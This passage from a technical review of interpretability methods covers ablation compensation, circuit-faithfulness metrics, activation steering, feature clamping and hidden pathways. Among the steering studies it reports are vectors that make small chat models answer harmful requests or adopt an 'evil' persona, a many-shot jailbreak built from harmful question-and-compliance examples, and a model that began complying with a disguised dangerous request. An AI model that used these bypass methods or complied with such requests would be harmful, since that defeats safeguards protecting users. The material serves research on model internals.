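$H$ is the fall in the gap between the two names' logits, and $D$ is the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads. $R$ is the gain when heads that normally suppress the predicted name suppress it less, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the network made up for 0.97 logits of the direct loss, with 0.51 from $B$ and 0.32 from $R$.

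They then compared Pythia models that had each lost 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. This is partly because the smaller model has much more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits against 0.2. The same ablation score can therefore mean very different things in models of different sizes.

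The rest of the network can also compensate when heads are degraded rather than deleted. Gupta and colleagues also stored the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model at 4-bit precision, with deliberately poor calibration. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### What an ablation score measures

An ablation score combines what the component contributed, what the replacement value added and how later layers responded. *Causal Interventions*, an online note on interpretability methods, treats the score for a single component as a lower bound on one kind of causal role, because later layers compensate for part of the damage. But spoofing, the damage caused by the replacement value itself, raises the score, so without further measurements a researcher cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

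One reply is that researchers can measure direct and total effects separately. With the normalisation scale fixed, they can calculate the direct effect on a logit from an ordinary run using simple arithmetic, without putting the network in an unnatural state. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect shows how much the rest of the network changed the result, and a breakdown like Gupta and colleagues' shows where.

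Whether the direct or total effect better measures a component's importance depends on the case. If a backup head takes over only after ablation, the direct effect better describes what the original head contributed in the unmodified run. If a later MLP cancels most of a head's contribution in every run, the total effect is more accurate, because the direct effect counts the canceled output. The direct effect also misses a component's influence through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects even though these layers had almost no direct effect.

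*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) keeps backups from compensating for an ablated component by holding selected later components at their original values. This can also help expose wrong-mechanism success, but it creates another artificial mixture, in which a backup behaves as if the missing component were still present.

### How the choice of ablation affects circuit scores

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which they call its faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula

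$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the average task score, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\emptyset$ the model with everything ablated. The choice of ablation therefore affects both the numerator and the denominator.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used a simpler score in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the share of the full model's logit gap that the circuit preserves. The original researchers had reported 87% for the IOI circuit. The score could rise above 100% or fall below 0% depending on whether the test ablated whole components or single connections, which value it inserted, and which token positions it ablated. Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, so a good average could hide large errors in both directions.

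A toy model compiled from a known program shows why no ablation setting is simply correct. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. This connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, the circuit must also work out that a name comes next under zero ablation, while mean ablation supplies that information.

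The choice of ablation method also affects which circuit looks best. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit Li and Janson found of the same size as the researchers' hand-built IOI circuit had a 29% lower loss. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built one had 84–85% lower losses, which would suggest that the hand-built circuit was poor.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and counted how often the circuit with the higher faithfulness score behaved worse on held-out prompts. In comparisons between the reference IOI circuit and altered versions of it, this happened 33.9% of the time under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation. In comparisons between altered circuits on another benchmark task, the order reversed, with 9.9% for mean ablation and 18.2% for zero ablation. Resampling had a lower rate on that task, 4.5%.

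Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, in which the hypothesis determines the replacement values. If a researcher claims that a head detects only whether a name is repeated, its output on one prompt with a repeated name should be interchangeable with its output on any other such prompt. The researcher makes all the swaps the hypothesis allows and checks whether the behaviour survives. The full procedure treats every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so Miller and colleagues consider it impractical in many cases.

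*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) settled for mean ablation, although the researchers who proposed causal scrubbing had objected that replacing activations with their averages can push a model off-distribution and remove variation it depends on. In early tests on these transformers, even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. A circuit that passes a mean-ablation test may therefore still fail causal scrubbing.

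## Steered and clamped states that no prompt produces

Patching and most forms of ablation insert values that the network computed on some input, or an average of such values. In steering, the researcher chooses both the direction and the size of the change, so the result may not be a state the model could reach by itself. Clamping raises the same problem when the chosen value exceeds any that the feature takes on real text. Mishra and colleagues proved that, almost surely, no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly. However, the distance between that state and natural ones depends mainly on the steering strength.

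### Why no prompt matches a steered state

Fix a layer, and let $F(s; \Theta)$ be the state at the last token of prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\Theta$. A steered state is reachable if some other prompt $s'$ satisfies

$$F(s'; \Theta) = F(s; \Theta) + \lambda v$$

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ prompts of ten tokens alone. But if $v$ were random, the probability of it moving a state exactly onto one that a prompt produces would still be zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half.

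Real steering vectors are not random. The same network that produces the states also produces the difference-of-means vector, so its weights could in principle make the two sides agree. To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues define a collision function, which is zero exactly when the steered state matches the other prompt's state:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert F(s'; \Theta) - F(s; \Theta) - \lambda v(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

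The proof uses the fact that the states of a transformer with a smooth activation function such as GELU are real-analytic in the weights, which means that they equal their Taylor series around every point. A difference of means is a sum of such states, so $v(\Theta)$ and $g(\Theta)$ are real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. For example, a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots.

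It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which $g$ is positive. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. In one, they switch off most of the network so that the state depends only on the prompt's length. In another, a single attention head copies information from the first token where the two prompts differ. Since $g$ is not zero everywhere, randomly initialised weights have zero probability of producing a match. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability of a match in at least one pair is also zero. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to trained models using a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely give different states and that a finite number of training steps preserves this.

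The theorem requires at least two prompts in each of the sets that define the vector. With a single pair, the vector is $v = F(s_+) - F(s_-)$, so steering $s_-$ at strength 1 gives exactly $F(s_+)$ at the last token. Steering then amounts to activation patching, and the steered state is natural because the prompt $s_+$ produces it.

In a further theorem, Mishra and colleagues let an adversary choose the vector so that the steered state equals another prompt's state at one position. The two runs almost surely diverge at the next position, because the vector was fitted to the difference between the prompts at one token and that difference changes at the next. A prompt could reproduce a whole steered run only if a coincidence of probability zero occurred at every position.

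The theorem does not cover quantisation, which stores numbers at low precision and can round different states to the same value. But Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a 4-bit version of Llama, and steered states again failed to match.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They used two steering vectors, with 10 prompts for each. Subtracting one made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and adding the other gave them an "evil" persona.

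The first experiment used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, to try to convert steered states back into text. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural states in all three models, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

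The paper plots the distances but doesn't list them in a table. In Llama, the best token for a natural state was at a distance of about 0, while the best token for a steered state was still far from 0. The axis on these plots runs to about 15. Gemma's distances can't be compared with Llama's because Gemma's activations are much larger.

Part of this failure follows from the set-up. At the layer where the researcher adds the vector, a prompt token's steered state differs from its natural state by exactly $\lambda v$, so the distance between them is $|\lambda|\,\lVert v \rVert$, which cannot be 0. More informatively, other tokens rarely came closer. When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise nearly so, even at high steering strengths. When they ran the reconstructed prompts, the models behaved as if unsteered.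 Steering had moved the state away from the original prompt without bringing it near another one, at least among prompts of the same length that a token-by-token search could find.

The second experiment allowed longer prompts. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers, which sometimes makes models stop refusing. Mishra and colleagues placed 1 to 64 such examples, with answers from the steered model, before a test question. They then compared the unsteered model's states on the question and its answer with the steered model's states on the same text without the examples.

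In Llama, the distance between prompted and steered states rose as the number of examples grew. It should have fallen if the examples had the same internal effect as steering. The prompt with no examples came closest to the steered states, while those with 32 and 64 examples, which did get past refusals, produced states further away. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two methods reach a similar result by different means. The trend was much weaker in Qwen, Gemma and the 4-bit Llama, where the distance barely rose but did not fall.

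There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Adding dozens of examples changes a state in many ways unrelated to refusal, and straight-line distance includes all of them. The examples could shift the state along the refusal direction, as steering does, while larger changes in other directions hide the similarity. Measuring the shift along the steering vector alone would test this. The behaviour may also be less similar than the success rates suggest, because Mishra and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Given 64 examples, Llama answered one request for a hacking program by describing a social media program to promote a secure network.

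Several other searches also failed. An automatic prompt optimiser called GEPA tended to write prompts that told the model to repeat the steered answer, and in the example shown the model still refused. Prefix tuning, which adds trainable vectors in front of the prompt, did not reproduce the steered answers either. The theorem does not apply to prefix tuning, because the vectors need not correspond to real tokens. These failures are evidence that matching prompts are hard to find, and the theorem already rules out exact matches.

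### Exact equality and approximate closeness

Exact equality with a state that some prompt produces is a very strict standard. Suppose a state had only one coordinate and prompts produced every multiple of 0.001 between 0 and 1. No prompt would produce a steered state of 0.5003, but some prompt would produce 0.500, which differs from it by only 0.0003.

Ordinary batched computation can fail the same standard, though nobody would conclude that batching produces a different model. When a computer processes several prompts together, rounding errors differ slightly from those in a single run. Mishra and colleagues found that natural states in batched runs no longer matched their own prompts exactly, so they accepted a match when one token was about ten times closer than the next best.

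A more useful criterion would allow a tolerance. A steered state $\hat{h}$ is reachable within $\varepsilon$ if some prompt $x'$ satisfies

$$\lVert h(x') - \hat{h} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

If the states at other positions also match and the later layers magnify differences in that region by at most a factor $L$, the output differs by at most $L\varepsilon$ from one that a prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues leave this kind of closeness to future work. Their experiments give some evidence that the steered states they tested were not close to any natural state, but this evidence covers only two vectors, three small models and the prompts they searched.

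The theorem also concerns states, not behaviour. Many different states lead to the same next token, so it does not follow that no real prompt elicits what a steered model does, though the paper suggests this in places. In one of the paper's own tests, the prompt contained a steered answer and an instruction to copy it. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced the text word for word, although its activations did not match the steered ones. Copying is a trivial way to produce an answer, but the test shows that the same output can come from a different state. The comparisons of ways to bypass safeguards support the narrower conclusion that bypassing a safeguard by steering does not establish that a prompt can do the same.

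### How output changes with steering strength

The distance $|\lambda|\,\lVert v \rVert$ grows in proportion to strength, but the effect on the output does not. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive how the output depends on strength in a simplified model that converts each context's state into token scores with a single matrix. They assume the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

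For a difference-of-means vector, the key quantity is a token's log-odds $M(z)$. It is the token's average log probability over contexts that express the target concept, minus its average over contexts that do not. It follows from their definitions that steering reweights the original probabilities $p(z \mid c)$:

$$p_\lambda(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, e^{\lambda M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\, e^{\lambda M(z')}}$$

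A token's probability rises as long as its log-odds exceed the current average over all tokens. Stronger steering raises that average, so most tokens eventually fall below it and become less likely. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds keep becoming more likely. The table gives a made-up example with three tokens.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Token A ($M=0$) | Token B ($M=1$) | Token C ($M=2$) | Rise in loss |
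|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.75 |

Suppose B and C are both words about joy. Steering toward joy at strength 1 makes both more likely, but at strength 4 nearly all the probability goes to C, and B becomes less likely than it was without steering. A researcher who measured only the probability of B would conclude that steering makes joy words more likely at strength 1 and less likely at strength 4.

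The loss also rises slowly at first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that for small $\lambda$

$$\Delta \text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lambda^2 \sum_c \pi_c \operatorname{Var}_c(M)$$

where $\pi_c$ is how often context $c$ occurs and $\operatorname{Var}_c(M)$ is the variance of the log-odds over the next token. There is no term proportional to $\lambda$, so steering at a tenth of the strength costs about a hundredth as much. This bears directly on the non-surjectivity theorem. At any strength other than zero, the steered state is almost surely unreachable, yet the damage to the model's predictions shrinks towards nothing as the strength falls.

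Real language models followed these patterns fairly well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered 11 models, with a few million to several billion parameters, towards 12 concepts such as joy, lying and medicine. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was lowest near zero strength and curved upwards on both sides. As strength increased, the probabilities of most concept-related tokens rose and then fell. The share of answers that another language model judged to express the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases it dropped again at higher strengths because punctuation had become the most likely next token.

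### Why strong steering makes output incoherent

The loss keeps growing with intervention strength in the simplified model, but it levelled off in the real models because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block uses it and again before computing the final scores.

Suppose a natural state has length 10 and a researcher adds a vector of length $s$ at right angles to it. After the sum is rescaled to length 1, the part that came from the prompt has length $10/\sqrt{100 + s^2}$, which is 0.89 for $s = 5$, 0.71 for $s = 10$ and 0.20 for $s = 50$. Later layers still receive the information about the prompt, but at a smaller scale as $s$ grows.

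Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out the limit. If $R(\lambda)$ is everything that later blocks add to the residual stream, the final token scores are

$$y(\lambda) = \mathrm{LN}\big(h + \lambda v + R(\lambda)\big)\, W^\top$$

where LN is the rescaling step and $W$ converts the result into scores. Every block reads a rescaled input, so $R(\lambda)$ stays bounded however large $\lambda$ becomes. LN ignores overall length, so dividing its input by $\lambda$ makes no difference to the result. The contributions of $h$ and $R$ then shrink to zero, and the scores approach $\mathrm{LN}(v)\,W^\top$.

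At this point, the prompt no longer affects the output. If the researcher also steers each generated token, the model has the same next-token probabilities at every step, whatever it has already written, so always taking the most likely token would repeat one word forever. The output is no longer coherent text, but it still relates to the concept. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for "medical" included "cardiovascular" and "patients".

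Taimeskhanov and colleagues give no general threshold for this breakdown, and the available measurements suggest that there isn't one. Mishra and colleagues' persona vector worked at strength 2 in Qwen but gave "garbage" in Llama and Gemma, so they used strength 1 for those two. These strengths multiply vectors of different lengths, so a strength is hard to interpret without knowing the lengths of the vector and of the activations it changes.

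In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at layer 40 of 80, along a direction that separates asking the user a clarifying question from answering directly. The natural states at that layer had a median length of 12.1, and the added vector had a length of up to 12. On 50 test prompts, the model asked for clarification 40% of the time without steering, 0% at −12 and 86% at +12, with a steady rise in between. Its answers stayed fluent and on topic throughout.

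A shift equal in length to the state can therefore leave a model coherent. There is also evidence here that the unmodified model uses the direction. When Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at every layer, the rate of clarifying questions fell from 42% to 18% in one half of the data and from 46% to 10% in the other, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing a steering strength by finding the point where output clearly degenerates, then looking below it for the strength that best expresses the concept within a set limit on the loss. The best strength varies between prompts. This method is a sensible way to limit side effects in use, but fluent output does not guarantee a natural state. Some researchers instead steer along curved paths that stay close to natural states.

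### Clamping beyond a feature's natural range

Clamping is steering along a feature's direction with a strength that depends on the prompt, so very high values cause the same loss of information about the prompt. Unlike most steering vectors, a feature has a natural range that researchers can measure. It is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest, so negative values never occur naturally, and neither do values above its maximum.

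Whether multiplying a feature's value takes it outside its range depends on which value is multiplied. Anthropic clamped the "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum, which is outside its range by definition. Other experiments multiply a feature's value on one prompt, which may be well below its maximum. According to Grant and colleagues, some experiments in Anthropic's 2025 work on circuits multiplied feature values by up to 15.

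That work includes *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of MLP layers. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features they had found on an English prompt. When they set the synonym features to six times their activation on that prompt, which they call an "unnatural strength", the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. The synonym overtook the antonym at about four times the original activation in all three languages.

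In some experiments, the effect of steering depended heavily on which feature was activated and where, which is evidence against the objection that a large enough push will produce almost any output. In one, the model had begun to comply with a disguised dangerous request. Activating a feature for that specific request, at ten times the value it had later in the same answer, could make the model refuse at once. When Lindsey and colleagues instead activated features that respond to the request's key word in general, the probability of an immediate refusal never rose above 6% at any strength they tried. In another experiment, features for a planned rhyme changed the last word of a line of poetry only when the researchers activated them at the line break before that line, where they are naturally active.

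Steering may need high multiples because the chosen features capture only part of the signal that a concept normally adds to the state. If they capture a quarter of it, a researcher has to multiply them by four to restore its full strength. The total would then be normal, but its composition would not be, because all of it would lie along the captured directions. High multiples can also be a sign of a poor fit. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the features for Texas with those for another place. California's features changed the answer to "Sacramento". Places that are not US states needed stronger activation, and the researchers suggest that these fit less naturally into the model's existing steps.

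How researchers choose the steering strength also affects how much a success proves. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a search for the most effective coefficients, from 1 to 30 for one group of features and from −30 to −1 for a competing group. These coefficients scale the features' directions, so they are not multiples of natural activations. With suitable values, the model correctly answered every example it had previously got wrong. A search this wide has many chances to find values that work, so the result would be more convincing alongside the same search on unrelated features and the lowest strength at which the answer changed.

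## When an unnatural state changes the computation

Grant and colleagues call divergence from natural states harmless when it does not affect what later layers compute, and pernicious when it activates parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive or changes behaviour in contexts the researcher did not test.

### Changes that later layers ignore

The simplest harmless change is one that the next weight matrix maps to zero. The null space of a matrix $W$ is the set of all such changes:

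$$\mathcal{N}(W) = \{v : Wv = 0\}$$

If $v$ is in the null space of $W$, then $W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$, so adding $v$ to $h$ doesn't change the layer's output. In an example from a talk by Grant and colleagues, $W$ has rows $(1, -1)$ and $(2, -2)$, and $v = (1, 1)$. The states $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 1) + v = (4, 2)$ both give $(2, 4)$.

The intervention does change the individual products, so the first output is computed as $4 - 2$ instead of $3 - 1$. This doesn't affect a claim about the whole multiplication, but it could mislead a researcher who wants to know how much one weight contributes.

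Grant and colleagues show how such a cancellation can produce a misleading result. Suppose a layer computes $y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$ and its decision depends on the sign of $y$. If $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on natural inputs, only $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect the decision on those inputs. Patching $h_2$ from the source $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ into the target $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$, and $y$ falls from 1 to −1, the source's value. The patch therefore appears to show that $h_2$ determines the decision. Grant and colleagues think this exact balance is unlikely in practical models, but learned patches can use a related combination of directions, an effect known as the subspace illusion.

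The definition extends from a single matrix to any function $\psi$, such as all the layers after the intervention. The behavioural null space of $\psi$ for a set of states $X$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X\}$$

This set contains the changes that leave the final output the same for every state in $X$. Such a change can still alter intermediate layers, so it can undermine a claim about one of those layers.

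A change in the null space of a matrix stays there at any size, but a change in the behavioural null space may not. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, outputs 0 at $z = 0$. Adding 0.6 to $z$ leaves the output at 0, but adding 1.2 raises it to 0.2. So a steering vector that is harmless at one strength may not be harmless at twice that strength.

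Some variables matter to later layers only through their sign. Grant and colleagues call the directions that encode such a variable a behaviourally binary subspace. If $z_b$ is the part of state $h$ in this subspace, and $h'$ differs from $h$ only in that part, then

$$\operatorname{sign}(z_b) = \operatorname{sign}(z'_b) \;\Rightarrow\; f(h) = f(h')$$

where $f$ is the later computation. Suppose natural states pair a second variable $a$ with $b$, so that $(a, b)$ is $(5, 4)$ on some inputs and $(1, 1)$ on others. Patching $b$ from the smaller state into the larger gives $(5, 1)$, a pair that never occurs naturally. The output doesn't change, because $b$ is still positive. A researcher who claims to have found the direction that encodes $b$ loses nothing from this divergence.

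### Null spaces in real models

In trained models, null spaces are usually approximate, and a direction in one matrix's null space may still affect the output by another route. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final state into token scores. In GPT-2 small, this matrix maps about a dozen of its 768 input directions to nearly zero. Some neurons in the last layer have large output weights and write almost entirely into these directions.

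These neurons affect the output through the scale $S$ used in the final layer normalisation. If $v$ is in the unembedding's null space and adding it raises the scale to $S'$, every token's score is multiplied by $S/S'$. With two tokens scoring 4 and 2, doubling the scale gives 2 and 1. The order is the same, but the probability of the leading token falls from 0.88 to 0.73. This kind of change affects claims about the model's confidence, but not claims about which token the model ranks first.

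To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages, once with the scale free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large difference for six of the suspected neurons, where in some cases only a small part of the effect remained.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the same mechanism by retraining GPT-2 medium to work without normalisation. Ablating the retrained model's three main confidence neurons had no effect on the loss. The retraining itself may explain part of this, since the effect of ablation also shrank in a control model that kept its normalisation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found a similar SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B. It lies near the unembedding's null space and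 has an unusually large effect on how spread out the output probabilities are.

A very large activation can also affect the computation when the model's weights respond to it only weakly. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) examined "massive activations", a handful of coordinates in the residual stream whose values can be orders of magnitude above the rest. In three Llama models and one Qwen3 model, most of the matrices that read the residual stream respond less to these coordinates than to others. But the suppression is partial, so the response is not negligible once it is multiplied by a huge activation. For the attention block's value projection, one of the most strongly affected matrices, the paper's scores imply that the typical massive coordinate still drew about 28–43% of the average squared response, even in the layer that suppressed it most.

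### A hidden pathway in a three-unit network

A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active under an intervention and influences the output. Grant and colleagues construct one in a network small enough to check by hand. It reads a state with four coordinates and has three units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

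$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is $s = u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and the network assigns a state to class A if the score is positive and to class B otherwise. There are two natural states in each class, here called A1, A2, B1 and B2. The mean-difference vector from B to A is

$$\delta = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) - (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$$

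| State | Coordinates | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

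Adding δ moves both B states into class A, so judged by behaviour, the patch works in both cases. But B1 + δ gets its whole score from $u_3$, which is zero on all four natural states. For B1, the patch therefore produces the expected answer through a unit the network never uses to recognise class A.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch changes the class only by activating this pathway. That is true of B1 but not of B2, since B2 + δ gets its score from $u_1$, at exactly the value $u_1$ has on A1. But the inputs to $u_1$ differ. On A1, the weighted sum of 0.75 comes entirely from $h_1$, while on B2 + δ a third of it comes from $h_4$, which is zero in both natural A states. A claim that $u_1$ detects class A would still hold under this patch, but a claim about which coordinates drive $u_1$ might not.

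They support their conclusion by projecting the patched states back onto the natural ones, which here form the line segment between A1 and A2. After projection, the network no longer assigns the patched states to class A, which they take as confirmation that divergence had caused the change. However, both patched states project to the midpoint of the segment, the only point on it where the network's score is zero. The projection would therefore undo the patch whichever unit had produced the score, and it does so for B2 as well as for B1. Looking at which units are active is a more informative check in this network.

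The paper also proposes a more general test based on the behavioural null space. The test fits a flat surface to the natural states nearest the patched one, projects the patched state onto that surface, and treats the remainder as the divergence. It then adds this remainder to other natural states. If no output changes by more than a set tolerance, the divergence counts as harmless.

The test's result depends on what counts as the output. In the toy network, the leftover is a change in $h_4$ of −0.5 for B1 + δ and +0.5 for B2 + δ. If the output is the score, both count as harmful at any tolerance below 0.25. If the output is only the predicted class, adding the leftover from B1 + δ to the four natural states changes none of their classes, but adding the leftover from B2 + δ moves B2 into class A. The test then passes B1 + δ, even though that patch used the hidden unit, and fails B2 + δ, which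 did not use it. Grant and colleagues say that the test is approximate and may fail, especially when an effect depends on context.

### Effects that appear only in some contexts

A dormant behavioural change has no visible effect in some contexts but alters behaviour in others. Let $T$ be the set of contexts a researcher tested and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of all contexts, and let $\mathcal{N}_T$ and $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{C}}$ be the behavioural null spaces over each. A change $v$ is dormant if

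$$v \in \mathcal{N}_T \quad \text{but} \quad v \notin \mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{C}}$$

To illustrate this, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number $c$ that comes from the context. The network now computes three scores and picks the highest, with ties going to the earlier letter:

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

| State | $y_A$ | $y_B$ | $y_C$ | Network picks C when |
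|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 + δ | 0.25 | 0.25 | $c - 0.5$ | $c > 0.75$ |
| B2 + δ | 0.25 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | $c > 1.25$ |
| A1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | $c > 1.25$ |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | $c > 1.5$ |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | $c > 1.25$ |

When $c$ is at most 0.75, B1 + δ gives the intended answer A, the same as the natural state A1. Just above 0.75, its answer becomes C, although A1 would still give A and an unpatched B1 would still give B. According to the paper, the context alone would not produce C below $c = 1$. This is true, but the actual threshold is 1.25, because C's score has to exceed 0.25, not just zero. The patch therefore causes the wrong class when $c$ is between 0.75 and 1.25, a range twice as wide as the paper's figures suggest. B2 + δ, which does not activate $u_3$, has no such range.

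The change is dormant only in the predicted class. The patch on B1 raises C's score by 0.5 in every context, so a researcher who recorded all three scores would see the difference well before it changed an answer. In a language model, the equivalent would be to compare the full next-token probabilities, not just the top token, with those of natural runs.

### Why the harm depends on the claim

In their talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish between finding "a" pathway that does something and finding "the" pathway that does it. The patch on B1 supports the weaker claim, since activating $u_3$ makes the network answer A, but it is misleading evidence for the stronger one. Liu and Chen, who later planted hidden pathways in pretrained models to test detectors, make this explicit. They define an intervention as pernicious for claims about the natural mechanism if its result depends on later computation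 that does not occur in natural runs with the same output.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) provides an example from real language models. It uses function vectors, which are steering vectors built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model convert verbs from present to past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The experiments tested whether the vectors could restore the task on prompts whose worked examples had been shuffled so that the answers no longer matched the questions.

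If steering recreates the state that the model uses for the task, copying that state from a correct prompt should also work, as should adding a vector scaled to the size of the natural difference. The table shows how much each intervention changes the correct answer's log-probability advantage over an alternative, scaled so that 1 is the gain from copying the correct prompt's final-token state at the chosen layer and every later layer.

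| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. They reliably moved the models towards the right answer on 64 new prompts, which is good evidence that the vectors can control the models in the settings tested, but poor evidence that the models normally do the task by changing their state in this way.

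Two further results weaken the claim about mechanism. In Qwen, three other task-related directions of the same length worked at least as well as the intended vector, although none of the alternatives did in Llama. When Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse.

The failed copy is limited evidence because it changed only the last token's state at one layer, while the earlier tokens still carried the shuffled examples. The model may store the task across several positions or build it in later layers. Shih and colleagues chose these tasks and layers because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often steering vectors behave like this.

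Another of their experiments gives better evidence for mechanism. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. Then they edited the activations at a written state to encode a different value, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the model's answer changed to match. A push towards a fixed answer would not produce this pattern, because the right answer depends on an operation the model applies after the edit.

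A function vector for the 80% version also seemed to work, producing the intended next step on 64% of new examples. However, only about 6–13% of its squared length lay in the directions that the successful edit had used. Someone who looked only at the outputs could conclude that the two interventions change the same internal variable.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that steering establishes a "control handle". To claim that the model itself uses the variable being steered, they would want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of input, affects little else, and combines sensibly with the model's other computations.

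The wording of papers often allows the stronger reading. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the method supported. They attributed the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Their pilot study classified claims by their wording, and a researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" something may mean only that a probe can decode it.

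### How far large test sets help

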